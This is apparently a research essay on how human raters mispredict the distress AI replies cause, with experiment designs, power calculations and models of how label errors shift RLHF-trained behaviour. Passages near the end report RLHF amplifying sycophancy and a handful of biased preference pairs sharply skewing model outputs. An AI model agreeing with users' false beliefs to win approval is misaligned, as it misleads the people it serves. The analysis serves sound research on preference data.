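People who know that someone else is less used to an experience may still correct too little for the difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Shocking Will Others Find Lady Gaga?*, Campbell gives the example of a visitor who asks a local whether the desert is too hot for a hike. Even if the visitor mentions being unused to heat, the local may adjust the answer too little. Reminding experienced raters that users are new to abusive material could also have a limited effect.

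It is hard to estimate from these experiments how large the error would be among raters. Reading five copies of a joke is far less exposure than reading threats for months, so the error in raters could be much larger. But jokes and vacuum cleaners don't threaten anybody, and some people may become more sensitive to abuse as they read more of it. The error also depends on the user being new to such content. If a companion chatbot has belittled someone every day for three months, a desensitised rater may judge that person's reaction to the latest insult quite well.

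### Does the wording of the question create the impact bias?

The measured size of the impact bias depends heavily on what researchers ask after the event. Levine and colleagues, who think that people predicting their feelings often misread the question, tested this on 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, some students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording barely changed the predictions.

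After the election, people's reports depended heavily on whether the question mentioned it. Among supporters of McCain, who lost, those asked how they felt in general were far happier than they had predicted. The gap was 1.44 standard deviations of ratings across people, where 0.8 counts as large. Those asked how they felt about Obama's victory were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Across both candidates' supporters, predictions correlated with reports at 0.89 when the later question mentioned the election and 0.30 when it didn't.

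Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent the misreading. Students predicted how happy they would be in general if they got a lower exam grade than they expected. Some first predicted how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grade did disappoint them, answering these extra questions cut the overprediction of unhappiness from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale. Misreading may therefore explain about two-thirds of the error in this case.

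They also combined 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants in total. Predictions exceeded experience by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, but the average error was −0.01 when researchers asked immediately about feelings toward the event itself.

Levine and colleagues classified the experiment about racism as one that asked a general question about mood after a delay. Its first part produced an error of 2.15 standard deviations, the largest of any study they list. Volunteers might have reported more distress if the survey had asked how they felt about the racist remark. But the wording of the question can't explain why so many of them chose to work with the person who made the remark.

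Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, misclassified or miscoded others, and pooled conditions designed to produce opposite effects. After Wilson and Gilbert's changes, the error for immediate questions about the event rose from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. For delayed questions about the event, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

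In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded some studies without applying the same rules to the rest. They also showed that even with the recoding, general questions asked after a delay still produced the largest error. Each disputed average comes from only seven studies, and recoding two or three can change it substantially, so neither side's figure for immediate feelings deserves much confidence.

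Part of the disagreement was about whether a report still counts as immediate if it comes two minutes after the event. Levine and colleagues tested this by repeating an earlier experiment in which people read a newspaper article about a child's death. One group read only a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their average forecast was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Three other groups read the article and reported their feelings at different moments.

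| When readers reported their feelings | Average reported | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.33 | +0.59 |
| After questions such as how well written the story was | 3.41 | +1.51 |
| After a neutral two-minute video | 2.93 | +1.99 |

Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to predicting how a disturbing output will affect its reader, and the error more than tripled within minutes. Levine and colleagues do not count the immediate error as a significant bias, because it missed the usual threshold after they adjusted for comparing several groups. It would have met the threshold without the adjustment, so people may slightly overpredict even what they feel at the moment of reading.

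The comparison with rating is limited because these forecasters saw only a summary, whereas raters see the whole output before they make a forecast. The article was also about a stranger's child, so the study is a better guide to graphic or upsetting content than to a reply that insults the reader.

People can have strong feelings about an event for a long time even when their general mood is normal. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday emotions were no different from before, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when the researchers asked about the attacks. A user might likewise feel fine most of the week and still feel sick whenever they remember what a chatbot told them.

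People can sometimes predict such feelings years ahead. In *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, Doré, Meksin and colleagues followed 202 American adults for ten years and asked them to predict, on a five-point scale, how sad, fearful and angry they would feel about the attacks. The average error was −0.13 for predictions one year ahead, −0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) for two years and +0.16 for seven.

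That accuracy may not extend to raters. Participants made their predictions after living through the attacks, and the researchers found that participants' current and remembered feelings both helped make the predictions accurate. A rater who guesses how a stranger will feel next month about a reply has no such feelings to draw on. Only about a tenth of the 2,117 people who answered the first survey completed all four, although they were similar to those who dropped out in age, politics and other background characteristics.

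Studies of negative emotion published between 2019 and 2023 found overprediction much more often than underprediction, but they haven't settled the dispute. Some measured single emotions such as regret and others measured general mood, and researchers don't yet know whether that choice affects the result.

Even a well-established average error would be a poor guide to the error in any one forecast. Levine and colleagues mention another meta-analysis, covering 16 studies, in which the correlation between people's predicted and actual feelings averaged only 0.28, so the people who expected to feel worst were often not the ones who felt worst.

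### The expected error in different conditions

The earlier reply told a panicking user that everyone else manages without a fuss. A calm, experienced rater would probably underpredict how much its contempt hurts as the user reads it, because the rater isn't strongly on the user's side, hasn't felt that panic recently, and has read many worse remarks. If the label instead concerned the user's general mood the next day, the rater would be more likely to overpredict the harm, because the rater would be thinking about the remark and the user might not be.

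The table gives the sign of the error that each condition would produce on its own. Real labels involve several conditions at once, and no experiment has combined them, so we can't just add the signs together. The signs are hypotheses to test in a rater pool.

| Condition | Expected sign of the error in predicted distress | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user is the target, and the rater doesn't identify with them | Negative | Moderate: one experiment compared outsiders' estimates with targets' own reports |
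| The user is a bystander to a remark about another group | Positive | Moderate: distress and behaviour agree, but in a single scenario |
| The user is the target and depends on whoever insults them | Positive for anger, negative for fear | Weak: one staged job interview |
| The material is new to both rater and user | No error from familiarity | Weak: inferred from the comparison groups in desensitisation experiments |
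| The material is familiar to the rater but new to the user | Negative | Moderate for jokes, pictures and noises, weak for abuse |
| The rater is calm and the user is already hurt or frightened | Negative | Moderate: several experiments show that predictions shift, but few measure the error |
| The rater is strained and the user is calm | Positive if the strain resembles the harm, otherwise unclear | Weak and mixed |
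| The label concerns the peak feeling while reading | Between zero and moderately positive | Disputed |
| The label concerns general mood hours or days later | Positive | Strong for the direction, disputed for the size |

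## Testing for the error in AI preference data

The signs in the table come from ball games, job interviews and newspaper articles, and people may behave differently when they rate chatbot replies. To find out, a developer needs to measure both what raters predict a person would feel on receiving an output and what people do feel when they receive it. Preference datasets contain at most the predictions. Researchers have found odd patterns in the labels, and have compared what people expected from chatbots with what they experienced. This work doesn't settle the sign of the error, but it helps in planning a test that could.

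### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who gave conflicting scores to the same or nearly the same item. PRISM and PluriHarms allow this, but few other preference datasets do, because the same person seldom rates anything twice. The researchers converted each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and paired the prompts whose numbers were most alike. They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's scores for it differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

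By that definition, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and on 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the overall 20%, presumably because the raters who contributed the most pairs were more consistent.

In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, a rater gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. One rater scored a chatbot's friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference to report in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in another 14. One rater gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

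In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. Demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these raters out in advance.

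Nobody measured how the outputs made anyone feel, so we can't tell whether removing unreliable raters brings the ratings closer to the truth. The unreliable raters may underrate harm, but the stricter ratings could just as well be exaggerated. Part of the link between unreliability and lower harm ratings may also come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Many of the prompts also have little to do with feelings. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it, which is alarming, but neither score is a prediction of how an output would make the rater feel.

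Consistency checks miss a steady forecast error, just as they miss a steady misreading of the question. A calm rater who predicts distress of 4 whenever users feel 7 passes every check despite an error of −3. A rater whose forecasts alternate between 2 and 6 when users feel 4 would fail the checks but have no error on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. For labels that depend on feelings, filtering could make the model worse if the removed raters were closer, on average, to what users feel.

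### Raters under strain

A rater's judgments may also change over months of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and put off practical suggestions. They reason that people treat their own mood as evidence when they judge things, and that distress makes people want closeness and safety. A strained rater might therefore prefer a reply that tells the panicking user at length how frightening this must be before it suggests practising the slides.

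They predict that raters' preference for unconditional comfort rises steadily with the total time they have spent on distressing content. Their other four predictions are about models trained on such labels. These models would comfort users most on prompts about trauma, loneliness and loss, and would have a higher ratio of comfort to practical suggestions. Models whose raters worked under different conditions would differ most on prompts like these. When a user hints at suicide, affected models would be more likely to offer support than a stock refusal. But a company could train a model to be comforting on purpose, so only the prediction about exposure time tests the raters directly. Outsiders can't check that prediction because companies hold the data.

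A company could test for this error by looking at when raters' choices change. If distressing prompts in the preference work cause the strain, choices should drift within a session as those prompts accumulate. If the strain comes from content moderation that the same people do on other days, their choices should shift some time after those assignments. Raters who share an employer might also shift together when the rules change or sensitive prompts surge. An auditor who doesn't know who gave which label could still use timestamps to look for sudden changes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their hypothesis loses support if the labels stay stable once the auditor accounts for changes in topic, model and rating rules.

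They also say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have described violent material, heavy workloads and little support.

A clear drift in raters' choices wouldn't reveal the forecast error. Suppose raters choose the comforting reply 50% of the time at the start of a shift and 60% at the end. They may have projected their own need for comfort onto calm users. They may have come to understand frightened users better, as the teachers who had just been left out of a ball game may have understood the bullied girl. Or they may have been tired and picked whichever reply opened warmly. Desensitisation could push the labels the other way, so a stable average might hide two opposing changes. Researchers would need to know what users felt to tell these explanations apart.

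### What people expect from chatbots and what they feel

A few experiments have compared expected and actual feelings about AI, though the participants weren't raters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely and disconnected they expected to feel after a 15-minute activity, then how they felt afterward. Those who chatted with an AI companion expected 43.56 on a 100-point scale and reported 34.46, an overprediction of about 9 points. Those who watched YouTube overpredicted by about 8 points, so the error isn't peculiar to AI. Predictions about talking to another person showed no reliable error.

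The same people answered both sets of questions. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing comprehension checks, and most of these hadn't recognised that they had first predicted their feelings and later reported them. The results held when the researchers included them, but asking one person for both a prediction and a report could cause the same confusion in other studies.

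De Freitas and colleagues then used separate groups. One group imagined a week of daily chats and predicted how much each chat would reduce their loneliness, while another group had the chats. The first group expected an average drop of 4.37 points, and the second reported a drop of 5.91. This is weak evidence of misprediction, because the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled all seven days. The groups didn't differ reliably on any single day, or in an analysis that accounted for repeated answers from the same person.

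People still expected too little of newer models. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and predicted how supportive and how judgmental an AI and a human stranger would be. They said which they would rather talk to, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one for a five-minute text chat. The 529 people who talked to GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6 rated the AI less judgmental than they had expected and 1.07 points more supportive, a large change. Those who had chosen a human and got one received 0.69 points less support than they had expected.

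People who had wanted to talk to an AI felt more empathy from it than those who had wanted a human. But when Shi and colleagues had a language model score the transcripts, it rated the AI's messages equally empathetic in both groups. A rater who sees only the transcript could hardly predict the difference in how much empathy people felt, so a test should record whether they wanted an AI's help.

These experiments differ from rating in two ways. Participants made their predictions before seeing any of the conversation, whereas a rater reads the reply first. The chatbots were also friendly, and people who underestimate how much a friendly chatbot will comfort them could overestimate or underestimate how much a contemptuous one would hurt them.

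A rater must also work out how the user felt before the reply arrived, and outsiders often get this wrong. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares writers' own reports of their emotions with outside readers' labels for the same text and finds a significant mismatch. Readers who were demographically similar to the writers did better. In the customer-service chats in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside annotators labeled as neutral some messages that the participants who wrote them marked as annoyed.

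Observers' labels may be almost useless for some feelings. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested computer models trained on observers' labels. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 at predicting how pleasant or unpleasant speakers said they felt, and about 0 at predicting how agitated they felt. When the subject mattered personally to the speaker, the score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Raters might likewise recognise that someone worried about a talk feels bad without seeing how agitated they are. But this research is about reading an existing emotion, and a rater also has to predict how a reply will change it.

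### Feelings during a chat and weeks later

How people feel during a chat can be a poor guide to how they feel about it later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm, joked and claimed to have feelings, while others were cold and formal. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but the difference had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth.

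Ratings of helpfulness showed no such pattern, so people seem to have got used to the chatbot's charm without finding it less useful. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more after each chat but made no detectable difference to their emotional health after a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

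Good feelings after one conversation may not last. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt happier after chatting with an AI than after writing a journal entry on the same topic, especially on topics such as depression or guilt. Participants rated their happiness only in the moment. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked people for longer in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice, but their well-being didn't improve. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the chat and again two weeks later.

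How AI compares with human company may also change over time. De Freitas and colleagues found that 15 minutes with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as the same time with another person. But the 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which daily texting with a human peer helped more than daily texting with an AI. Participants who texted a human had briefly met that person beforehand, which may explain some of the difference.

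People may also change their minds about a chat when they discover what it did to them. *Who's in Charge?* separates conversations that could have misled or disempowered a user from those with signs that this had happened. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false still got more approval than usual, presumably because the users hadn't noticed. Approval was much lower when users had acted against their own values, and these conversations often included regret. Some users had sent messages that the AI had written for them and later felt the words weren't their own. The ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, and because each rating covers a whole conversation, it can't show which reply caused the regret.

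These results suggest that a test of forecast error should measure feelings at least twice. Someone may be upset by a reply but later be glad of the advice, or may be pleased by a reply that embarrasses them a week later.

### A direct test on raters

The closest experiment on preference judgments tested beliefs about an AI agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, and someone who doubts it will prefer the long one. In the paper's study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities also changed their preferences. A false belief can therefore affect a preference label, and a simple intervention can change that belief. Nobody seems to have run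 the equivalent experiment on raters' beliefs about how an output would make them feel.

A developer could test for this error with the panicking user's blunt reply. The developer would recruit people from the rater pool who have a presentation coming up and randomly divide them into two groups. One group would see the usual rating screen, read a prompt like one they might have written, and predict how the blunt reply would make them feel immediately and a week later. The other group would chat with the AI about their own presentation, get the blunt reply, and report how they felt at those same two times. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average, so comparing the predictions with the reported feelings gives the forecast error.

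Another group should receive the same advice without the contemptuous remark. People with a talk to give are already nervous, so the reply doesn't cause all the distress they report. The comparison also matters for training, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Suppose forecasters predict distress of 6 with the remark and 3 without it, while recipients report 7 and 5. Both forecasts are too low, but the forecasters think the remark adds 3 points of distress when it adds only 2, so a label that compares the two replies would overstate the remark's harm.

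Everyone should answer identically worded questions, since a change of wording alone can create an apparent error. The questions should ask separately about anger, fear, shame and sadness, because errors about different emotions can cancel out in a single score. The first questions should come straight after the reply, before any others distract people from it. The later ones should ask how people feel about the reply now, because people often misremember how they felt a week ago. It would also help to ask what people did, such as whether they gave the talk, since the empathy gap may affect predictions of behaviour more than predictions of feelings.

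Raters usually have to predict a stranger's feelings rather than their own. To test how accurate such predictions are, the developer could show forecasters some of the real conversations, with the participants' permission and without identifying details, and ask how each participant felt. Comparing each prediction with that participant's own report would give an error for every conversation as well as an average.

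The same experiment could test whether strain makes raters less accurate, which drift in the labels alone can't show. The developer would randomly assign raters to make their forecasts at the beginning or end of a shift that already includes distressing material, so nobody would have to read anything extra. If the forecasts made at the end of the shift were further from what recipients reported, the strain would have made the raters less accurate.

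### Why different people should forecast and experience

Asking the same people to predict their feelings and then giving them the reply would be cheaper, but predicting could change what they later feel or report. To predict how a particular reply would feel, they have to read it, so the insult can't surprise them when it arrives in a chat. Someone who has predicted distress of 6 may also report 6 to seem consistent, or may watch for signs of distress and notice more of it than they otherwise would.

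De Freitas and colleagues similarly worried that asking people to rate their loneliness before a chat made loneliness more prominent in their minds. In several experiments they had asked both before and after the chat, but in the final one they asked only afterwards.

A developer can measure whether forecasting a reaction changes how people later report it. A random half of the people due to receive the blunt reply could forecast their reaction a few days earlier, with the reply hidden among many others. If they later report about the same distress as the people who made no forecast, the developer can have the same people forecast and report in future, which is cheaper. The developer could also use this half to check whether the people who expect to feel worst are the ones who do, which isn't possible when separate groups forecast and report.

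### How many people the test needs

Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.3 points. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{0.3^2} \approx 392.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The factor of 2 appears because both averages are uncertain. If each person gives both answers, and the differences between the two answers also have a standard deviation of 1.5, the factor disappears and the study needs 196 people in total instead of 784.

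The actual saving may be smaller. If the forecasts and the reports each have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard deviation of their differences is also 1.5 only when the two correlate at 0.5. At the average correlation of 0.28 that Levine and colleagues mention, it rises to 1.8 and the test needs about 282 people.

A developer that cares only about large errors needs far fewer people. Detecting an error of a full point takes about 36 people per group. Measuring the error in the predicted gap between two replies takes more people, because the calculation combines the forecasts with reports from two groups of recipients. If each forecaster makes predictions for both replies and the predicted gaps also have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting an error of 0.3 points takes about 588 people in each of the three groups.

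These figures are for a single comparison. A validation sample, which is a small set of outputs with both forecasts and experienced feelings, needs enough outputs as well as enough people. Suppose the developer spreads 392 people per group over 20 insulting replies, and the true error varies between replies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of detecting an average error of 0.3 across insulting replies in general drops from 80% to about 50%, because the 20 replies may not be typical. With 100 replies, the chance is about 72%. A developer who wants separate estimates for insults, graphic descriptions and blunt medical news needs a full sample for each.

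People who leave before the one-week survey are a bigger problem. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed the four weeks. At that rate, a developer would have to recruit about 440 people to end up with 392. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of the chatbot users dropped out, and at that rate the developer would have to recruit about 509.

Recruiting more people doesn't help if the most upset participants leave. Suppose 392 people stay and report average distress of 4, while the 117 who left would have reported 6. The true average is 4.46, so the result is 0.46 points too low, which is more than the error the test was meant to detect. Accurate forecasters would then seem to overpredict harm. The developer should therefore collect the first answers before anyone can leave, pay people for the final survey even if they stopped the chat early,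 and check whether those who left were more upset at the start.

### Consent and outputs too harmful to use

This test upsets people on purpose, so an ethics committee should review it first. Unlike the women in the staged job interviews, participants should know in advance that the chatbot may say upsetting things, that they can stop at any time without losing pay, and that they will get a full explanation. With a review board's approval, De Freitas and colleagues told some people that their chatbot was human, then told them the truth at the end. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout the study.

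However, warning people changes what the test measures. Someone who has been warned to expect rude remarks can dismiss them as part of the experiment, and will probably be less upset than a user who gets them without warning. The forecasts will then look more exaggerated than they are. The developer can reduce this effect, but not remove it, by giving a single warning that covers many chats, most of them pleasant.

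The explanation also interferes with the survey a week later. If the researchers explain the insult immediately, the later answers will come from people who know it was scripted. If they wait, some people will give their talk with the insult still on their minds. A committee might accept the delay for a mild remark about a talk that doesn't matter much. For anything harsher, the researchers should explain at once and give up the later measurement.

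The developer should exclude children, people in crisis, and anyone who recently had a painful experience related to the reply. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that studies which put raters under stress could retraumatise some of them. But these exclusions also remove the users who might suffer most. *Who's in Charge?* reports evidence of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 conversations with Claude. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have more than 3,000 like that. Raters who slightly overpredict the distress of healthy volunteers could still badly underpredict the distress of these users, so a developer shouldn't use results from volunteers to lower the harm scores of replies to people in crisis.

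Researchers should not send some outputs to participants in an experiment, such as threats or encouragement to self-harm. Developers don't need to measure feelings for most of these, because they would be harmful even if the reader felt nothing. The difficult cases are replies that would do harm mostly by causing severe distress, such as mocking someone whose child has just died. A developer could look for users who have already received such replies in ordinary use and are willing to describe how they felt, then ask raters to predict those feelings from the same conversations. These users wouldn't be a representative sample, because some of the people hurt most will have left the service and others will be especially keen to complain. But their reports would probably still be a better guide to prediction errors about severe distress than experiments with mild insults, because the errors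 may grow with the strength of the emotion.

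## Working out when the error would change the trained model

Suppose a validation sample shows that raters underpredict distress by a full point. The model trained on their labels might still be identical to one trained on perfect forecasts, or it might be noticeably harsher. That depends largely on whether the error is the same for both replies in a pair, and on how strongly training favours high-scoring replies.

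### A formula for the error

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) propose a simple formula for such errors. Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. People usually know which way their feelings will change but underestimate by how much, so their prediction falls between the two:

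$$\text{predicted feeling} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{feeling in the future state} + \alpha\times\text{feeling in the present state}.$$

An α of 0 means the prediction is correct, and an α of 1 means people expect to feel exactly as they would now. Suppose the blunt reply would bother a rater 2 out of 10 today and 6 out of 10 the night before their own talk. With an α of 0.5, the rater predicts 4 for that night, so the forecast error is −2.

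Loewenstein and colleagues describe another coffee-mug experiment, which allows a rough estimate of α for predictions about other people. Owners wanted $6.37 for their mug on average, and non-owners would pay only $1.85. Non-owners guessed that owners would want $4.39, and owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93. If we treat prices as a measure of feelings, α was about 0.44 for the guesses about owners and 0.46 for the guesses about non-owners. There seems to be no such estimate for people who rate AI outputs.

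Under the same formula, people overpredict a feeling when their future state dulls it. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who weren't on dialysis predicted that their quality of life on it would be 0.39, but dialysis patients reported 0.56. The patients had adapted to their treatment, and the others underestimated that adaptation. A rater who has never used a curt chatbot could likewise overpredict the distress of someone who has used one for months. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that focalism explains the dialysis result, because exercises meant to widen healthy people's focus lowered their estimates of patients' quality of life even further.

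They also warn that a single α is too simple as a general rule, because it implies that someone is equally bad at predicting thirst and cocaine craving. If a developer estimates α from replies to nervous speakers, it may not hold for replies to bereaved people.

### When the error cancels out

Suppose panic adds 2 points to the distress that any reply causes. A calm rater with an α of 0.4 then underpredicts the distress from every reply by 0.8 points, but still predicts the difference between any two replies correctly. If a calm reader would instead feel no distress from any reply, the same rater predicts 60% of the true distress. The prediction is then 0.4 points too low for a mild reply that causes distress of 1, and 2.4 points too low for a cruel one that causes 6.

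An error that is the same for every reply to a prompt does no damage at either stage of training. The reward model's predictions don't change, because they depend only on the gap between two rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ideal trained model doesn't change either, when training balances reward against staying close to the original model. Raters could therefore underrate the distress from every reply to grieving users by 3 points, and from every reply to nervous speakers by 1, without changing the ideal trained model.

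An error that scales distress also leaves the order of two replies unchanged if they differ only in distress. Suppose two replies are equally helpful but one causes 1 point more distress. Under the Bradley-Terry model, accurate raters would choose the gentler reply 73% of the time, and raters who feel 60% of the distress would choose it 65% of the time. The trained model still learns to prefer the gentler reply, though less strongly.

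This cancellation depends on comparing replies. If one rater scores the blunt reply and another scores the gentle one, an error in only one of the scores changes the gap between them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict scores out of 10 from simulated raters, then made some raters unreliable. With random errors in 30% of the raters, the model still explained more than half of the variation in scores. It explained less than 40% when half of the raters consistently scored too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale. The larger share of unreliable raters may account for some of that difference, but the researchers also judged that consistent distortions did more damage than random ones.

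### Two pairs where the rater picks the wrong reply

An error that scales distress up or down can reverse a choice when raters weigh distress against helpfulness. Suppose the right score for a reply is its helpfulness minus the distress it causes. Reply A gives a nervous speaker excellent advice with some contempt, and reply B gives weaker advice more kindly. The rater comparing them counts only 60% of the true distress. Reply C gives a patient a plain prognosis, and reply D softens it so much that the patient learns less. The rater comparing these two counts 150% of the true distress. The scores are made up for illustration.

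| Reply | Helpfulness | True distress | True score | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The rater picks A over B and D over C, although B and C are really the better responses. Many labels like the first would train a harsher model, and many like the second would train an overcautious one.

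In both pairs the true scores are close. To find out which pairs are at risk, a developer can divide the harsher reply's extra helpfulness by its extra distress. If the result is above 1, the harsher reply is really better. But a rater who feels 60% of the distress chooses it whenever the result is above 0.6, and so gets every pair between 0.6 and 1 wrong. A and B come out at 0.8. A rater who inflates distress by half gets pairs between 1 and 1.5 wrong, and C and D come out at 1.33. If few pairs in a dataset fall in these ranges, even a large forecast error will reverse few choices. (Checking this requires separate scores for helpfulness and distress, which many datasets lack.)

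Real raters don't always pick the reply they score higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, accurate raters would choose A over B 45% of the time, and raters who feel 60% of the distress would choose A 55% of the time. A reward model that fits the mistaken labels perfectly learns to subtract only 60% of the distress from every reply's score.

There is some direct evidence that such a change in weights alters a model's behaviour. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separate scores for many kinds of behaviour. For each prompt they picked the candidate reply with the highest total, then trained a model on those replies. Giving more weight to fulfilling requests produced models that were more helpful but also more harmful. This trade-off has the same form as the one between A and B, though the experiment wasn't specifically about readers'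 distress.

### From the labels to the model's behaviour

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace how a shift in labels passes through training. They had strained raters in mind, but their equations apply to any consistent error. Suppose raters would normally choose a reply with probability $p_0$, and an error raises this by δ in a share f of the labels. The average probability becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

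If the error affects 20% of the labels and raises the probability by 0.15 in those, the average rises by 0.03, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the new average exactly changes the reward difference between the two replies by

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \log\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12.$$

The reinforcement learning step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result multiplies the odds of producing the favoured reply instead of the other by

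$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda} = e^{0.12/0.1} \approx 3.3$$

when λ is 0.1. A model that would otherwise have produced the two replies equally often now produces the favoured one 77% of the time. A shift of three percentage points in the labels has become a shift of 27 points in behaviour.

The same calculation for A and B gives a larger change. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, training on accurate labels would lead it to choose A about 12% of the time. That would rise to about 88% if every rater felt only 60% of the distress, and to about 23% if only a fifth of the labels contained the error.

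These figures are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values for f and δ as examples, and nobody has measured either for forecast errors. The result is also very sensitive to λ. With λ at 1, the odds would rise by only 13%. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results with a value between 0.01 and 0.02, and at 0.02 the formula multiplies the odds by about 400. That factor shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula describes an ideal model, and a real model's behavior depends on its capacity and the training method.

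An error also matters less when the correct rewards are far apart. Suppose the gentler reply's correct reward is 0.5 points higher than the harsher one's. With λ at 0.1, the ideal model produces the harsher reply less than 1% of the time, and the 0.12-point error raises that to only about 2%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such errors make a whole kind of behaviour more common. The behaviour it studies is sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. With weak optimisation, sycophancy increases when replies that agree get a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. The effect is small if the original model almost always agrees or almost always corrects. By the same reasoning, a small labelling error won't make a model openly contemptuous if it almost never belittles anyone, but a model that is often a little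 curt could easily become curter.

The researchers also tested this on public reward models. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated many new replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A developer could run the same check with curt and gentle versions of the same advice.

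Forecast errors might cause some sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems more supportive. A rater who overestimates how much a correction would hurt has another reason to favour agreement. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Experiments with other biases show that small or moderate errors can have large effects. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took preference data with no bold text and added pairs of replies that differed only in bold text, always labelling the bold version as better. Adding just 0.7% biased pairs raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained with similarly biased rewards used more of the favoured formatting, especially when they kept producing new replies for scoring during training.

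Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated 60 raters who tended to favour answers signed with names associated with a particular gender or race. A rater with the average bias would choose the favoured kind of signature in about 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Training with DPO raised a model's use of that kind of signature from 50% to 96%.

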